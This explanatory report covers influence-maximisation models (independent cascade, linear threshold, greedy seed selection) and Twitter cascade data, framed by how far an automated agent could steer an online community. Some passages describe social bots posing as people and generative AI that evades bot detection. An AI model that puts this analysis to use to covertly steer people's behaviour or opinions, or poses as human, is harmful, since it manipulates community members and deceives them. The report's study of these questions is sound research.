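# How far an AI agent without a human-like profile could steer an online community: what influence maximisation predicts and where it fails

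## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing which few people in a social network to win over directly so that a product, habit or idea then spreads to as many others as possible. The computer scientists Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos gave the problem its standard mathematical form in 2003, in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*.

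Work on influence maximisation usually starts with a planner who has a map of the network and picks people for their place on it, often people with many connections. On aNobii, a social network for readers, an account with an empty profile became one of the best-known on the site without being picked this way. This happened after a change of default settings in July 2010 let members see who had visited their pages. The account belonged to a crawler, a program that visits pages and records what is on them. Aiello, Deplano and colleagues (2014) explain in *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* that they had set it up only to collect data.

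How far could an automated account that nobody placed, and that doesn't try to look like a person, steer what the members of a community do or think? The models used in influence maximisation predict how far a behaviour spreads once somebody has adopted it. But they assume that the account already has an audience, and the same term covers outcomes as different as forwarding a message and changing one's mind.

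### Who sees whom

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points with lines between some of them. For an online community, the points are the members and the lines are the links between them. In a directed graph, each line is an arrow. In *Viral Marketing and the Diffusion of Trends on Social Networks* (Wortman, 2008), an arrow from Ana to Ben means that Ana directly influences what Ben decides. On a site where people follow one another, Ana's posts reach Ben if he follows her, so the arrow points from the person followed to the follower.

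The direction of links is worth keeping because many go only one way. Members of aNobii could link to anyone without asking, and between 51% and 57% of links there ran in both directions. On Twitter in 2009, about 10% did (Cha, Haddadi and colleagues, 2010, *Measuring User Influence in Twitter*).

In an example community of five people, Ben reads Ana, and Chloe, Dev and Eva all read Ben. There are no other links. If somebody persuades one member to start keeping a public reading diary, that member is a seed, which means someone made to adopt the idea before it starts to spread. Every member who has adopted the idea, including the seeds, is active. In the simplest models, active members stay active.

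If Ana is the seed, the diary can reach all five people, through Ben. If Ben is the seed, it can reach only four, since Ana does not read Ben. Ana therefore has the larger possible reach, even though she has one reader and Ben has three. But if each reader has an even chance of copying a person they read, starting with Ben gives 2.5 diary-keepers on average and starting with Ana gives 2.25, because the diary spreads beyond Ana only if Ben copies her. Ana becomes the better choice only when the chance of copying is above two in three, so even in a network this small, follower counts alone do not settle whom to pick.

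If a sixth account joins and nobody reads it, no arrow leaves it, so it is the worst possible seed on this map. But if the site shows every member a list of recent visitors, the account can visit all five pages and all five members will see its name. This contact comes from platform mechanics, meaning the rules of a site that decide who sees what (notices, ranking, recommendation, default settings), and a map of follow links leaves it out. One could add five new arrows, but they would stand for something weaker than the old ones, because nobody chose to hear from the visitor the way Ben chose to read Ana.

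### Attention, action and opinion

The word "active" is deliberately vague. It can mean buying a phone, passing on a message or believing a rumour, and the mathematics is the same for each. Asking whether an account could steer a community requires more precise terms. Popularity is the attention an account receives, such as messages, visits, votes and followers. Influence is a change in what other people do or think that would not have happened without the account. An account can have either without the other, and it can change what people do without changing their opinions.

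Popular users often have little influence on what others do. Cha and colleagues collected the links and posts of some 54 million Twitter accounts and ranked about six million reasonably active users by followers, by retweets (how often others forward their posts) and by mentions (how often others write their name). Among the 10% of users with the most followers, rank by followers had a correlation of 0.122 with rank by retweets and 0.286 with rank by mentions, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The correlations were higher across all six million users, but largely because those with hardly any followers tied at zero retweets and mentions. Only two people, Ashton Kutcher and Puff Daddy, were in the top 20 on all three measures. *Influence and Passivity in Social Media* (2010) found that having many followers on Twitter did not imply the power to make them click on a link.

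Both studies infer influence from traces of behaviour, which are an imperfect proxy. The most retweeted accounts in Cha and colleagues' data included news sites and services that collect links from elsewhere. Someone who forwarded a story from one of these might well have found it somewhere else an hour later and forwarded it anyway. Mentions are even weaker evidence of influence, because the most mentioned users were mostly celebrities, and a message to or about a celebrity is attention received, which is popularity by the definition above.

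*#DebateNight* (2018), a study of Twitter traffic around the first US presidential debate of 2016, describes the reverse case. One account with no followers set off a chain of retweets that reached 58 users. Another, with two followers, posted a single tweet that others retweeted 18 times. Both ranked in the top 1% by estimated influence. However, half of the accounts with very few followers and very high estimated influence had since been suspended or scored very high on a test for automation, so some of the retweets may have come from bots promoting other bots rather than from people responding to an unknown account.

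The remaining idea is opinion, which can stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the two of them bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. Nobody's views have changed, although a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals. People joined because others had joined, and most of them would have stayed out of a smaller riot.

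Granovetter then replaces the person with threshold 1 with somebody with threshold 2. The window still breaks, but the riot ends with a single rioter because nobody has a threshold of 1, even though this crowd is almost as ready to riot as the first. Opinion can therefore also shift without visibly affecting action. An account could make many members more willing to do something, and the site's records would show no change because too few others had gone first. Researchers have to ask people what they think, ideally before and after they encounter the account, and ask a comparable group that never encountered it. Platforms routinely log clicks, votes and messages, which is one reason evidence about action is so much easier to find.

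### What an account shows and what people believe about it

Researchers have used the word "bot" for almost anything automated. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, reviewed 103 papers on automated social media accounts and found that authors often used the same term to mean different things. They proposed sorting the accounts by how closely each imitates human behaviour and by what its operator intends.

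| Imitation of people | Malicious | Neutral | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fake grassroots supporters; copies of real users' accounts | Joke-writing bots | Chat bots for customers |
| Low to none | Spam bots | Nonsense bots | News bots; earthquake warnings; Wikipedia editing bots |

Stieglitz and colleagues reserve the name "social bot" for the top row. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, likewise define a social bot as a program that produces content and interacts with people while trying to emulate them. They cite the aNobii account as proof that a bot can gain significant influence "even unintentionally", although that account emulated nobody and so falls outside their definition. The slip is understandable, because most of the literature is about imitation and has no settled name for an account that gets attention without it.

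The grid also doesn't show whether an account discloses that it is a bot. Some of the joke-writing bots in the top row produce text much like a person's, but their profiles identify them as bots. Spam bots in the bottom row often don't disclose it, but any reader can tell at once that they are bots. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) notes that studies of Twitter sort accounts by disclosure, into "authentic" bots and disguised ones.

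This report distinguishes accounts by whether they imitate a person and whether they disclose that they are machines. An empty-profile agent is an automated account that shows no personal details and does not imitate a person. A declared agent is openly labelled as a machine, even if its writing sounds human. An account that poses as a person has a name, face or history that its operator invented or stole.

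An empty profile doesn't show that an account is automated, because plenty of people never fill in their profiles. On aNobii, Aiello and colleagues report, many members took the crawler for a human being, and rumours that it might be a robot began to spread only towards the end. Most members were therefore reacting to a silent and rather odd stranger, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people treat an agent they know to be a machine. It is also poor evidence about accounts with an invented life story, which can draw on other sources of trust. In a large experiment on Facebook that Ferrara and colleagues describe, over 20% of users accepted friend requests indiscriminately, and over 60% accepted one from an account with which they had at least one contact in common.

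Posing as a person has become easier since most of these studies appeared. Older bots gave themselves away by posting too often and too regularly and by relying on hashtags and stock phrases. According to *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), generative AI now lets bots write so much like people that traditional content-based detection no longer works. This also makes the rows of the grid harder to tell apart. The aNobii crawler wrote nothing for most of the time it ran, but an agent today can have a blank profile and write like a thoughtful regular of the forum, which makes it low on imitation by its profile and high by its writing.

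### Where the models came from

Field studies of how new farming and medical practices spread date from the middle of the twentieth century; formal models came decades later. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Schelling (1971) let two groups of counters move along a line or around a board whenever too few of their neighbours were of their own kind. He found that individual preferences could produce far more separation than anyone need have intended. Granovetter extended Schelling's idea of a threshold to strikes, voting, migration and the adoption of inventions. The question of whom to win over first came from marketing. In 2001 Domingos and Richardson, in *Mining the Network Value of Customers*, argued that a customer is worth more to a seller than the profit on her own purchases, because she may lead others to buy, who may lead others in turn. They called this extra worth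 her network value, estimated it from 2.8 million ratings on the film recommendation site EachMovie, and found that it was very high for a few users. A year later Richardson and Domingos, in *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing*, applied a simpler model to the review site Epinions, where more than 75,000 users had declared some 500,000 links of trust. Kempe and colleagues then studied the marketers' question using step-by-step models of spreading, including the sociologists' threshold models, and fixed in advance the number of seeds, the people to be won over first.

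Platform mechanics were part of this from the start. Most EachMovie users did not know one another, and Domingos and Richardson state that influence passed between them through the recommendation algorithm, since one user's rating of a film changed what the site suggested to another. On Epinions, trust links decided whose reviews a reader saw first. Besides reaching many people, a good customer to target on EachMovie therefore had to be likely to rate the film highly, and her ratings had to weigh heavily in the site's predictions for other people, who in turn had to be easily swayed by them. But the planner took these properties from old data. In both studies the network stays fixed while the product spreads, so no account gains readers along the way.

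## How the influence maximisation model works

A map of who reads whom, like the one of Ana, Ben and their readers, shows where an idea could travel but not how likely it is to get there. To calculate that likelihood, Kempe and colleagues assign a number to every arrow and set a rule for what happens at each step. At step 0, only the seeds are active. At each later step, some inactive members may become active, and the process ends when a step activates nobody new. Active members stay active, so studying opinions that people can reverse requires a different kind of model.

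Kempe and colleagues studied two rules for how adoption spreads. In the independent cascade model, which Goldenberg, Libai and Muller had already used for word of mouth in marketing, adoption passes from one person to another, and contact with a single adopter can be enough. In the linear threshold model, which builds on Granovetter's work on crowds, a person adopts once the combined influence of neighbours who have adopted is strong enough.

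### Cascades and thresholds

In the independent cascade model, the arrow from v to w carries a probability p(v, w). When v becomes active, v gets one chance to activate each inactive person that v's arrows point to, and succeeds with w with probability p(v, w). If the attempt works, w is active at the next step. If it fails, v never tries w again, though other people may. The attempts are independent, so w stays inactive only if all of them fail. When u and v both try, the chance that w becomes active is

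1 − (1 − p(u, w)) × (1 − p(v, w)),

which comes to 0.75 if both probabilities are 0.5. Having turned one friend down makes w neither more nor less open to the next.

In the linear threshold model, the arrow from v to w carries a weight b(v, w), and the weights of all the arrows into w add up to at most 1. One can think of the weight as an attention share, the fraction of what w sees, or gives weight to, that comes from v. Before anything spreads, each member draws a personal threshold θ at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After that, chance plays no further part. Member w becomes active as soon as

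(sum of b(v, w) over all active v) ≥ θ(w).

If active people hold 30% of w's attention, there is a 30% chance that this is enough to activate w. Each person's threshold is drawn at random because the planner doesn't know how hard that person is to persuade. Granovetter's model of riots used fixed thresholds instead, which makes influence maximisation far harder.

The two models can give different predictions for the same person. Suppose Chloe reads two people, either of whom alone would persuade her half the time. Together they persuade her 75% of the time in the independent cascade model and every time in the linear threshold model. The models also differ for members who read many accounts. In the independent cascade model, if every arrow has the same probability, a member who reads a hundred accounts may face a hundred separate attempts. In the linear threshold model, those hundred accounts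 share a total weight of 1, so a newcomer among them has very little influence. A common compromise, the weighted cascade, keeps the cascade rule but sets each probability to 1 divided by the number of accounts that member reads.

### Choosing the seeds

The influence function σ(A) is the expected number of active members at the end when the set A is seeded, including the seeds. The averages of 2.25 for Ana and 2.5 for Ben were values of σ for a single seed. The influence maximisation problem is to find, for a given network and number k, the set of k seeds with the largest σ. Trying every combination is infeasible, since a community of 1,000 people has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten.

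Choosing the k accounts with the most followers is an obvious shortcut that can fail. In this example, every attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. Two hubs, H and H', have the same four followers. A smaller account, C, has three followers that neither hub has. None of these seven followers has any followers.

| Seeds | Followers won on average | σ |
|---|---|---|
| H | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 3 |
| H' | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 3 |
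| C | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2.5 |
| H and H' | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 5 |
| H and C | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 5.5 |

Choosing two seeds by follower count would select H and H', but H and C together influence more accounts, because H already influences half of the accounts that H' could.

Overlap matters less when people rarely copy each other. If the probability is p instead of 0.5, H' adds 1 + 4p(1 − p) to H and C adds 1 + 3p, so C is the better partner only when p is above 0.25. When p is low, two hubs seldom waste an attempt on the same follower, and choosing by follower count works fine in this example. But Kempe and colleagues found the overlap problem in a real network of physicists who had co-written papers, where many of the best-connected people were clustered.

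### Flipping every coin in advance

H' adds 3 when nobody else is a seed and only 2 once H is one. A function with this kind of diminishing returns is submodular. In symbols, whenever the set S is part of a larger set T, and v is some other member,

σ(S plus v) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T plus v) − σ(T).

This is easy to check for three accounts but looks much harder to prove for every network, because σ averages over long chains of chance events that depend on one another. Kempe and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing when the chance events happen.

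We can decide whether v activates w by flipping a coin that comes up heads with probability p(v, w). The timing of the flip doesn't affect the outcome, so we can flip every coin before the process starts. An arrow is live if its coin came up heads and blocked if it came up tails. After the flips, nothing random is left, and a member ends up active exactly when a path of live arrows leads there from some seed.

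For any one set of coin results, each seed reaches a fixed group of people, itself included, and a set of seeds activates everyone who is in at least one of their groups. An extra seed v adds the people in its group whom no other seed reaches. If other seeds are added before v, they may already reach some of those people, so v adds the same number or fewer. Returns therefore diminish for each set of coin results. The function σ is the average over all possible results, weighted by their probability, and an average of functions with diminishing returns also has diminishing returns.

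H' adds a shared follower to the total only if the arrow from H' is live and the arrow from H is blocked, which happens a quarter of the time. Across the four shared followers, H' therefore adds one person on average, or two counting H' itself.

In the linear threshold model, drawing the thresholds in advance does not guarantee diminishing returns. Suppose Dev reads two people, each with weight 0.5, and has drawn a threshold of 0.8. Seeding one of them activates only that person, but seeding the other as well adds two people, the new seed and Dev, so returns increase. Kempe and colleagues found a different set of advance draws that does guarantee diminishing returns. Each member w picks at most one incoming arrow, choosing the one from v with probability b(v, w) and none with the remaining probability. The chosen arrow is live and all others into w are blocked.

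To see why this gives the same result, suppose w is still inactive, the people who were active before the latest step have total weight B on w, and those who became active in that step have total weight N. In the threshold process, θ(w) must be above B, so the chance that the newly active group activates w is N / (1 − B). In the live-arrow process, given that w's chosen arrow does not come from the earlier group, the chance that it comes from the newly active group is also N / (1 − B). The two processes match at every step, so they produce the same final sets with the same probabilities, and the counting argument applies here too.

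It follows that neither model allows synergy on average. The σ of ten seeds together can never exceed the sum of their individual σ values. Anyone who expects a few coordinated agents to achieve more than that sum needs a different model.

### Greedy selection and its guarantee

The greedy algorithm starts with no seeds. In each round, it calculates for each remaining member how much σ would rise if that member became a seed, then adds the member with the largest gain. It stops after k rounds. In the example, it picks H (or H', which ties with it), then C, and reaches σ = 5.5, the highest possible value.

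Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set. Suppose we are choosing two accounts and every attempt to activate a follower succeeds. Account P has followers 1, 2 and 3, account Q has followers 4, 5 and 6, and account R has followers 2, 3, 4 and 5. Greedy selection picks R first, because R gives 5 active members and P or Q gives only 4. Adding P or Q then activates that account and one new follower, for a total of 7. Choosing P and Q together would have given 8.

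Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum for any submodular function that starts at zero and never falls when the set grows. Since σ is such a function, Kempe and colleagues could apply the theorem to it.

Let OPT be the value of σ for the best k seeds, and let A be the seeds greedy has chosen so far. Adding all k of the best seeds to A would raise σ to at least OPT. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them to A separately sum to at least the gap between σ(A) and OPT, so at least one of them must close 1/k of the gap or more. Greedy picks the seed with the largest gain, so each round removes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k rounds, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of OPT. That is 25% for two seeds and about 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, about 37%, as k grows.

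This guarantee compares the greedy algorithm's result with the best possible result for the same number of seeds, so it doesn't set a minimum share of the community that the seeds will reach. If the best ten accounts in a network of 10,000 would produce 30 active members, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to produce at least about 19. The guarantee also assumes that σ can be calculated exactly. In practice, researchers estimate it by averaging many simulations, which is slightly less accurate, so the guarantee is usually stated as 1 − 1/e − ε, where ε is a small number that shrinks with more simulations.

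### Why finding the best seeds is hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

Kempe and colleagues show that influence maximisation is NP-hard by translating Set Cover into a network. In Set Cover, the problem is to decide whether some k sets from a given list together contain all n elements. The network has an account for each set and a follower for each element, with an arrow of probability 1 from each set's account to every element in that set. Some k seeds activate n + k accounts exactly when the corresponding k sets cover all the elements. A fast way to find the best seeds would therefore also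 be a fast way to solve Set Cover, which is NP-hard. Every activation attempt in this network succeeds, so the difficulty comes from overlapping audiences and not from chance. For linear thresholds, they instead translate the problem of finding k people such that every link in a network has at least one of them at an end.

The 2015 version of their article also shows that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can improve on greedy's guarantee of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best spread for every directed network. The proof starts from the problem of choosing k sets to cover as many elements as possible, and gives each element n identical followers so that the seeds themselves hardly count towards the total. A fast algorithm with a better guarantee for spread would then also beat 1 − 1/e for coverage, which is NP-hard. Khanna and Lucier have shown that better guarantees are possible when all links run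 both ways with equal strength.

Even for one given set of seeds, no fast method can compute σ exactly unless P = NP. *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization* (Požar, 2026) proves that the exact calculation is easy for an independent cascade of two steps but becomes this hard at three. By the third step, paths that share links can meet again at the same person, and their chances of success are no longer independent.

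### From one person to the whole network

Both models are special cases of the general threshold model. In this model, each member w has an activation function f(S), where S is the set of active people whom w reads. Its value is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the pressure on w. It is 0 when S is empty and never falls when S grows. As before, w draws a threshold θ at random and becomes active once f(S) ≥ θ. If f adds up the weights of the people in S, the model is the linear threshold model. If f(S) is 1 minus the probability that every attempt from S fails, the model gives the same results as the independent cascade model.

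This is general enough to include people who do nothing until several others have acted, and in those cases the guarantee no longer holds. Kempe and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any worthwhile fraction of the best spread for all such networks. The greedy algorithm might reach a handful of people where a better choice of starting points would have reached nearly everyone.

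In 2003 Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos conjectured that σ has diminishing returns whenever every member's f does, which would rule this out. Their 2005 paper, *Influential Nodes in a Diffusion Model for Social Networks*, proved it under a stronger condition, the decreasing cascade model, in which one person's failed attempt can never make the next person's attempt more likely to succeed. This excludes some reasonable cases. For example, suppose two people influence Dev with weight 0.5 each, and his threshold is unknown. If the first becomes active and Dev doesn't, his threshold must be above 0.5, so the second is now certain to succeed, where before the odds were even. Yet f rises by 0.5 each time, which meets the conjecture's condition.

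Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*, proved the conjecture in full. Diminishing returns for each person imply diminishing returns for the network, and the greedy guarantee follows. This makes the model much easier to test against real behaviour, because researchers can check whether the guarantee applies without observing whole cascades. They only need to check, for each member, whether one more adopter among the people that member reads has no more effect when several have already adopted than when fewer have.

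Mossel and Roch's proof compares four runs of the process, which start from a seed set A, a seed set B, the seeds A and B share, and all the seeds in either. They match up the random draws so that anyone active in the run from the shared seeds is active in both the A run and the B run, and anyone active in the run from all the seeds is active in at least one of them. Comparing the totals then gives submodularity. Using the same thresholds in every run can fail, because a person with a high threshold may hold out against A and B separately but give in to both combined. So they add the seeds in stages, and in the stage that adds the seeds found only in B, they in effect replace each threshold θ with 1 − θ. People who were hard to win over from A are then easy to win over from B. The averages don't change, because 1 − θ has the same distribution as θ.

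### When effort only raises the odds

So far the planner has been able to turn any chosen member into a seed. Marketing seldom works like that: most people who get a free sample do nothing with it. Kempe and colleagues therefore also let the planner spread a budget over several actions, such as advertisements, discounts and samples. A plan x lists how much to spend on each action, and h(x) is the resulting chance that a given member becomes a seed. More spending never lowers that chance, but it helps less when the planner has already spent more. The expected result of a plan is

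g(x) = sum over all sets A of σ(A) × (probability that exactly the members of A become seeds).

They prove that g also has diminishing returns. The planner can then divide the budget into small equal portions and spend each on whichever action raises g most at that point. With a budget of 10 units and ten possible actions, portions of 0.1 guarantee about 60% of the best achievable result, and portions of 0.01 about 63%.

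The best accounts to approach can depend on how likely they are to agree. Suppose the planner approaches two accounts and each agrees with probability q. Approaching H and H' gives 6q − q² active members on average, and approaching H and C gives 5.5q. If both accounts are sure to agree, these are 5 and 5.5, as before. At q = 0.5 the two plans tie at 2.75. Below that, H and H', the two hubs with the same followers, are the better choice because it is unlikely that both will agree.

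An automated account that contacts everybody fits this version better than the original one, because it resembles a single action with a small effect on many people. If it directly gives each of 1,000 members a 1% chance of taking up a habit, it creates ten seeds on average, but it can't choose which members they are. The guarantee no longer applies if returns to repeated effort increase at the start, as they would if members ignored the account the first two times and responded to the third. Other researchers have proposed a variant in which any effort the planner spends on a person also counts towards that person's threshold, so someone who ignored the campaign is still easier for friends to persuade later.

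### Making the computation practical

Simple greedy selection is slow because every round needs a fresh estimate of σ for every member. In 2007, Leskovec and colleagues sped it up with a method now called lazy greedy. A member's gain never increases as the seed set grows, so an old estimate is an upper limit on the current one. After H is selected, the old gains are 3 for H', 2.5 for C and 1 for each follower. Lazy greedy re-estimates H', which drops to 2, and then C, which stays at 2.5. It can then select C without re-estimating the seven followers, because their gains can't exceed 1.

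Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues (2012), in *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time*, made a bigger advance by working backwards. They repeatedly pick a member at random and trace the arrows back, flipping the coins on the way, to find everyone who could have activated that person. The chance that such a group contains at least one member of A is exactly σ(A) divided by the number of members, so the best set of seeds is the one that has someone in the most groups. Earlier methods with a guarantee took time proportional to the number of members times the number of links, while this one takes time proportional to their sum. For a YouTube network with 1.1 million members and 6 million links, the product is nearly seven trillion and the sum is about seven million, before other factors. The original version still ran slowly in practice, which *Influence Maximization* (2014) set out to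 fix. The running time also grew with the number of seeds, and a 2025 algorithm by Lakshmanan avoided that growth only for small numbers of seeds. Seddighin (2026), in *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time*, removed it for any number, as did Zhang (2026), working independently, in *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time*. Zhang developed the ideas and proofs with the AI model GPT-6 Astra ultra.

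Methods without a guarantee often perform just as well as those with one. Požar compared algorithms on 263 combinations of network and seed number, using networks of up to 2.39 million members. One method, which replaces simulation with a formula for each person's chance of becoming active, typically fell 0.6% short of the best result from any method that finished. IMM, a widely used reverse-sampling algorithm, reached the benchmark's sampling limits in 138 of the 263 cases. The simplest formula Požar tested chose its seeds in at most 0.71 seconds and usually beat choosing members by the number and strength of their links.

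The main obstacle to using these models is therefore now the activation probabilities rather than speed. Nine of Požar's networks are real, but the probabilities on them come from formulas, not from observing people. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (Spaeh, Haris and colleagues, 2026) offers a way round this with a fast algorithm, again with a guarantee, that works directly on records of past cascades. It chooses the seeds that would have reached the most people on average across those records. Like the Twitter data on retweets, however, such records don't show who would have posted the story anyway.

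## How much one well-placed agent achieves in cascade models

Researchers who don't know the activation probabilities in a network usually assume some and simulate the resulting cascades. Kempe and colleagues did this in 2003 on the physics co-authorship network whose best-connected members turned out to be clustered. It contains 10,748 researchers in high-energy physics theory, with links between about 53,000 pairs of co-authors. Each joint paper counted as a separate link, so frequent co-authors had more influence on each other.

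The experiments compared four ways of choosing up to 30 seeds: using the greedy algorithm, picking the people with the most links, picking the most central people (those with the shortest average distance to everyone else), and picking at random. In the linear threshold model, the greedy seeds activated about 18% more people than the best-connected ones and over 40% more than the most central ones. Random seeds did badly. The results were almost the same in the weighted cascade model, except that each method activated about 25% fewer people.

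When every link instead had the same activation probability, the result depended mostly on that probability. At 1%, each seed activated only about three further people on average. At 10%, a single well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network, and later seeds added little. Choosing the best-connected or the most central people as seeds activated about 2,415 people at first, but adding more of these seeds had little effect because the first was very likely to activate the others anyway. Random choice overtook both methods after 12 seeds because it sometimes picked people the first cascade had missed.

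The assumed probability therefore matters far more than the placement. Better placement increased the number of adopters by 18% or 40%, while raising the probability from 1% to 10% increased it from a handful to more than two thousand. A physicist in this network has about ten co-authors on average, so at 1% an average adopter wins over about 0.1 others, and the spread soon dies out. At 10%, an average adopter wins over about one other person, which is enough to keep the spread going, and the well-connected people whom a cascade tends to reach win over more.

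### The branching estimate

This reasoning gives a quick estimate for any network. Let R be the average number of further people that each adopter wins. One seed wins R people, they win R² between them, those win R³, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the seed, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

If each adopter brings in R more people on average, the expected total from one agent, including the agent, is 2 adopters at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. A small error in R therefore changes the estimate far more when R is close to 1 than when it is low. The estimate also ignores overlapping audiences, so it tends to be too high when friends of friends know one another.

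A seed may have a much larger or smaller audience than the people it wins. If the seed wins D people directly and each later adopter wins R, the expected total is

1 + D / (1 − R).

Placement affects D, the number of people the seed wins over directly, but not R, which depends on how readily everyone else passes the message on.

If R is above 1, the sum grows without limit, and only a shortage of new people stops the spread. Even then a cascade may fail at the start, because the first few adopters may happen to win nobody. In a large random network where every pair of people is equally likely to have a link, and links work in both directions, the chance q that one randomly chosen seed takes off solves

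q = 1 − e^(−Rq).

If the cascade takes off, it also reaches a share q of the network. The value of q is about 18% at R = 1.1, 58% at R = 1.5 and 80% at R = 2. At R = 1.5, then, a single seed has a 58% chance of reaching 58% of the network, and otherwise it reaches very few people. The average reach is 34% of the network, which is far from either outcome.

In real networks, some people have many more links than others, and these hubs can make large cascades much easier to start. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) gives the threshold for large cascades in random networks with uneven numbers of links. They become possible once r exceeds 1 / (1 + v²), where r is the average number of links multiplied by the activation probability, and v is the standard deviation of the number of links divided by its average. This threshold is 1 if everyone has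 the same number of links, but only 0.2 if the standard deviation is twice the average, because a cascade that would otherwise die out is likely to reach a hub. In networks with extremely large hubs, the threshold approaches zero as the network grows.

### How large real cascades are

Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, followed 74 million posts of web links by 1.6 million Twitter users over two months in 2009. They traced each link from the person who introduced it to that person's followers, then through successive layers of followers. The average cascade contained 1.14 people, including the original poster, and the median was 1, so a typical link got no reposts. A small fraction got thousands, and the longest chains ran to nine steps. If each person who posted a link led the same average number of others to repost it, a mean of 1.14 would put that number,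 R, at about 0.12.

Accounts in the follower network that Bakshy and colleagues collected had an average of 557 followers. Very roughly, a web link got one repost for every 4,000 followers of the person who posted it, a rate of 0.025%. This is about a fortieth of the lower probability in the physics experiments. The rate is low partly because many followers presumably never saw the post, and partly because others saw it and chose not to repost it. Other behaviours may spread much more readily than a web link, but anyone who assumes a probability of 1% or 10% for every connection between accounts on a site like Twitter needs a reason to expect a rate that high.

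These figures could be too high or too low. Bakshy and colleagues credited a repost to influence whenever somebody followed an earlier poster of the same link, so their counts, like other retweet data, include people who would have posted it anyway. The counts also leave out people who read a link and take it seriously without reposting it. The researchers also warn that getting someone to pass on a link doesn't imply influence over what that person buys or thinks about politics.

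Goel and colleagues used a larger collection of about a billion cascades, which began when Twitter users posted links to news stories, videos, pictures and petitions between July 2011 and June 2012. The average size was 1.3, so ten original posts led to three reposts. If R were the same at every step, it would be 0.23, and about 5% of all posts would be more than one step away from the original, but only about 1% were. These figures imply that an original post led directly to about 0.29 reposts on average, and each of those led to only about 0.05 more. One likely reason is that the posts with many reposts came largely from accounts with huge audiences, while the people who reposted them had audiences of ordinary size.

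The same pattern appears outside Twitter. *This Post Won't Go Viral*, a Messy Matters post by one of the researchers, summarises an earlier study with Watts and Goldstein that covered six settings, including Facebook and Yahoo's instant messaging network. In each, 70% to 95% of adopters who started on their own converted none of their contacts, and only 1% to 4% of cascades went beyond one step.

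About one in 4,000 cascades in Goel and colleagues' data reached at least 100 people, which still left 219,855 large cascades to study. They examined whether these had grown through long chains of sharing or through one account with a large audience. Their measure, structural virality, is the average number of steps between any two people in the cascade. It is about 2 when everyone reposts directly from one source, since any two reposters are connected through that source, and higher when the cascade spreads through long branching chains.

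Even among pictures and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the median structural virality was below 3. Petitions had a median between 7 and 8, and the largest news cascades came close to that. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and essentially zero for pictures and videos, so larger cascades were not much more chain-like than smaller ones. Goel and colleagues conclude that popularity depends mainly on the size of the largest broadcast, meaning the largest number of people who reposted from the same account. However, cascades of the same size varied a lot in structure, and some spread through many small steps.

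They then simulated a simple cascade model about 100 billion times on networks of 25 million people. The model came closest to the real data at r = 0.5, in a network with very uneven follower numbers. Under those conditions most cascades stay small, but occasionally one reaches a hub and grows large. The model produced less varied cascade shapes than those on Twitter, and by the branching estimate an r of 0.5 implies an average size of about 2, well above the 1.3 they measured. Still, the simulations show that rare, very large cascades are not evidence that each adopter recruits more than one other person on average.

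Both Twitter data sets date from when people saw mainly what the accounts they followed had posted or reposted. They provide little evidence about sites that recommend posts from strangers, where the site's ranking can give a post a large audience.

### Is it worth choosing the seed carefully?

Marketers have long hoped to find "influentials", unusually well-connected or persuasive people who can start a large cascade. In 2007 Watts and Dodds used simulations to argue that such people play only a limited part, and that large cascades depend mostly on enough people being ready to adopt early, whether or not they are well connected.

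Bakshy and colleagues tested how well a marketer could have picked influential Twitter users in advance. They used each user's followers, activity, joining date and past success in the first month to predict the average size of that user's cascades in the second. Only the number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's links before improved the prediction. Users in the top group each had more than about 1,870 followers and had averaged at least 6.2 direct reposts per link. The model predicted about 8.7 reposts per link for them, which is far above the overall average of 0.14 but still small.

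The model predicted group averages well, explaining 98% of the variation between them, but it explained only 34% of the variation between individual users. Nearly everyone who started large cascades had many followers and past successes, yet most people with those advantages didn't start any. The researchers also paid people to rate a sample of links for qualities such as interest and positive feeling. The more interesting links had spread further on average, but adding the ratings to the model did not improve its predictions.

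Whether hubs are worth their price depends on what it costs to recruit people. Bakshy and colleagues supposed that each user charges one cent per follower for a sponsored post, and that finding and managing each user adds a fixed cost. With no fixed cost, the least influential users gave more than fifteen times as much influence per dollar as the most influential. At a fixed cost of $100 per person, users with roughly average influence were still the best value. The most influential users became the best choice only at about $1,000 per person. This calculation assumes that sponsored posts spread like ordinary ones, which the researchers say only an experiment could establish.

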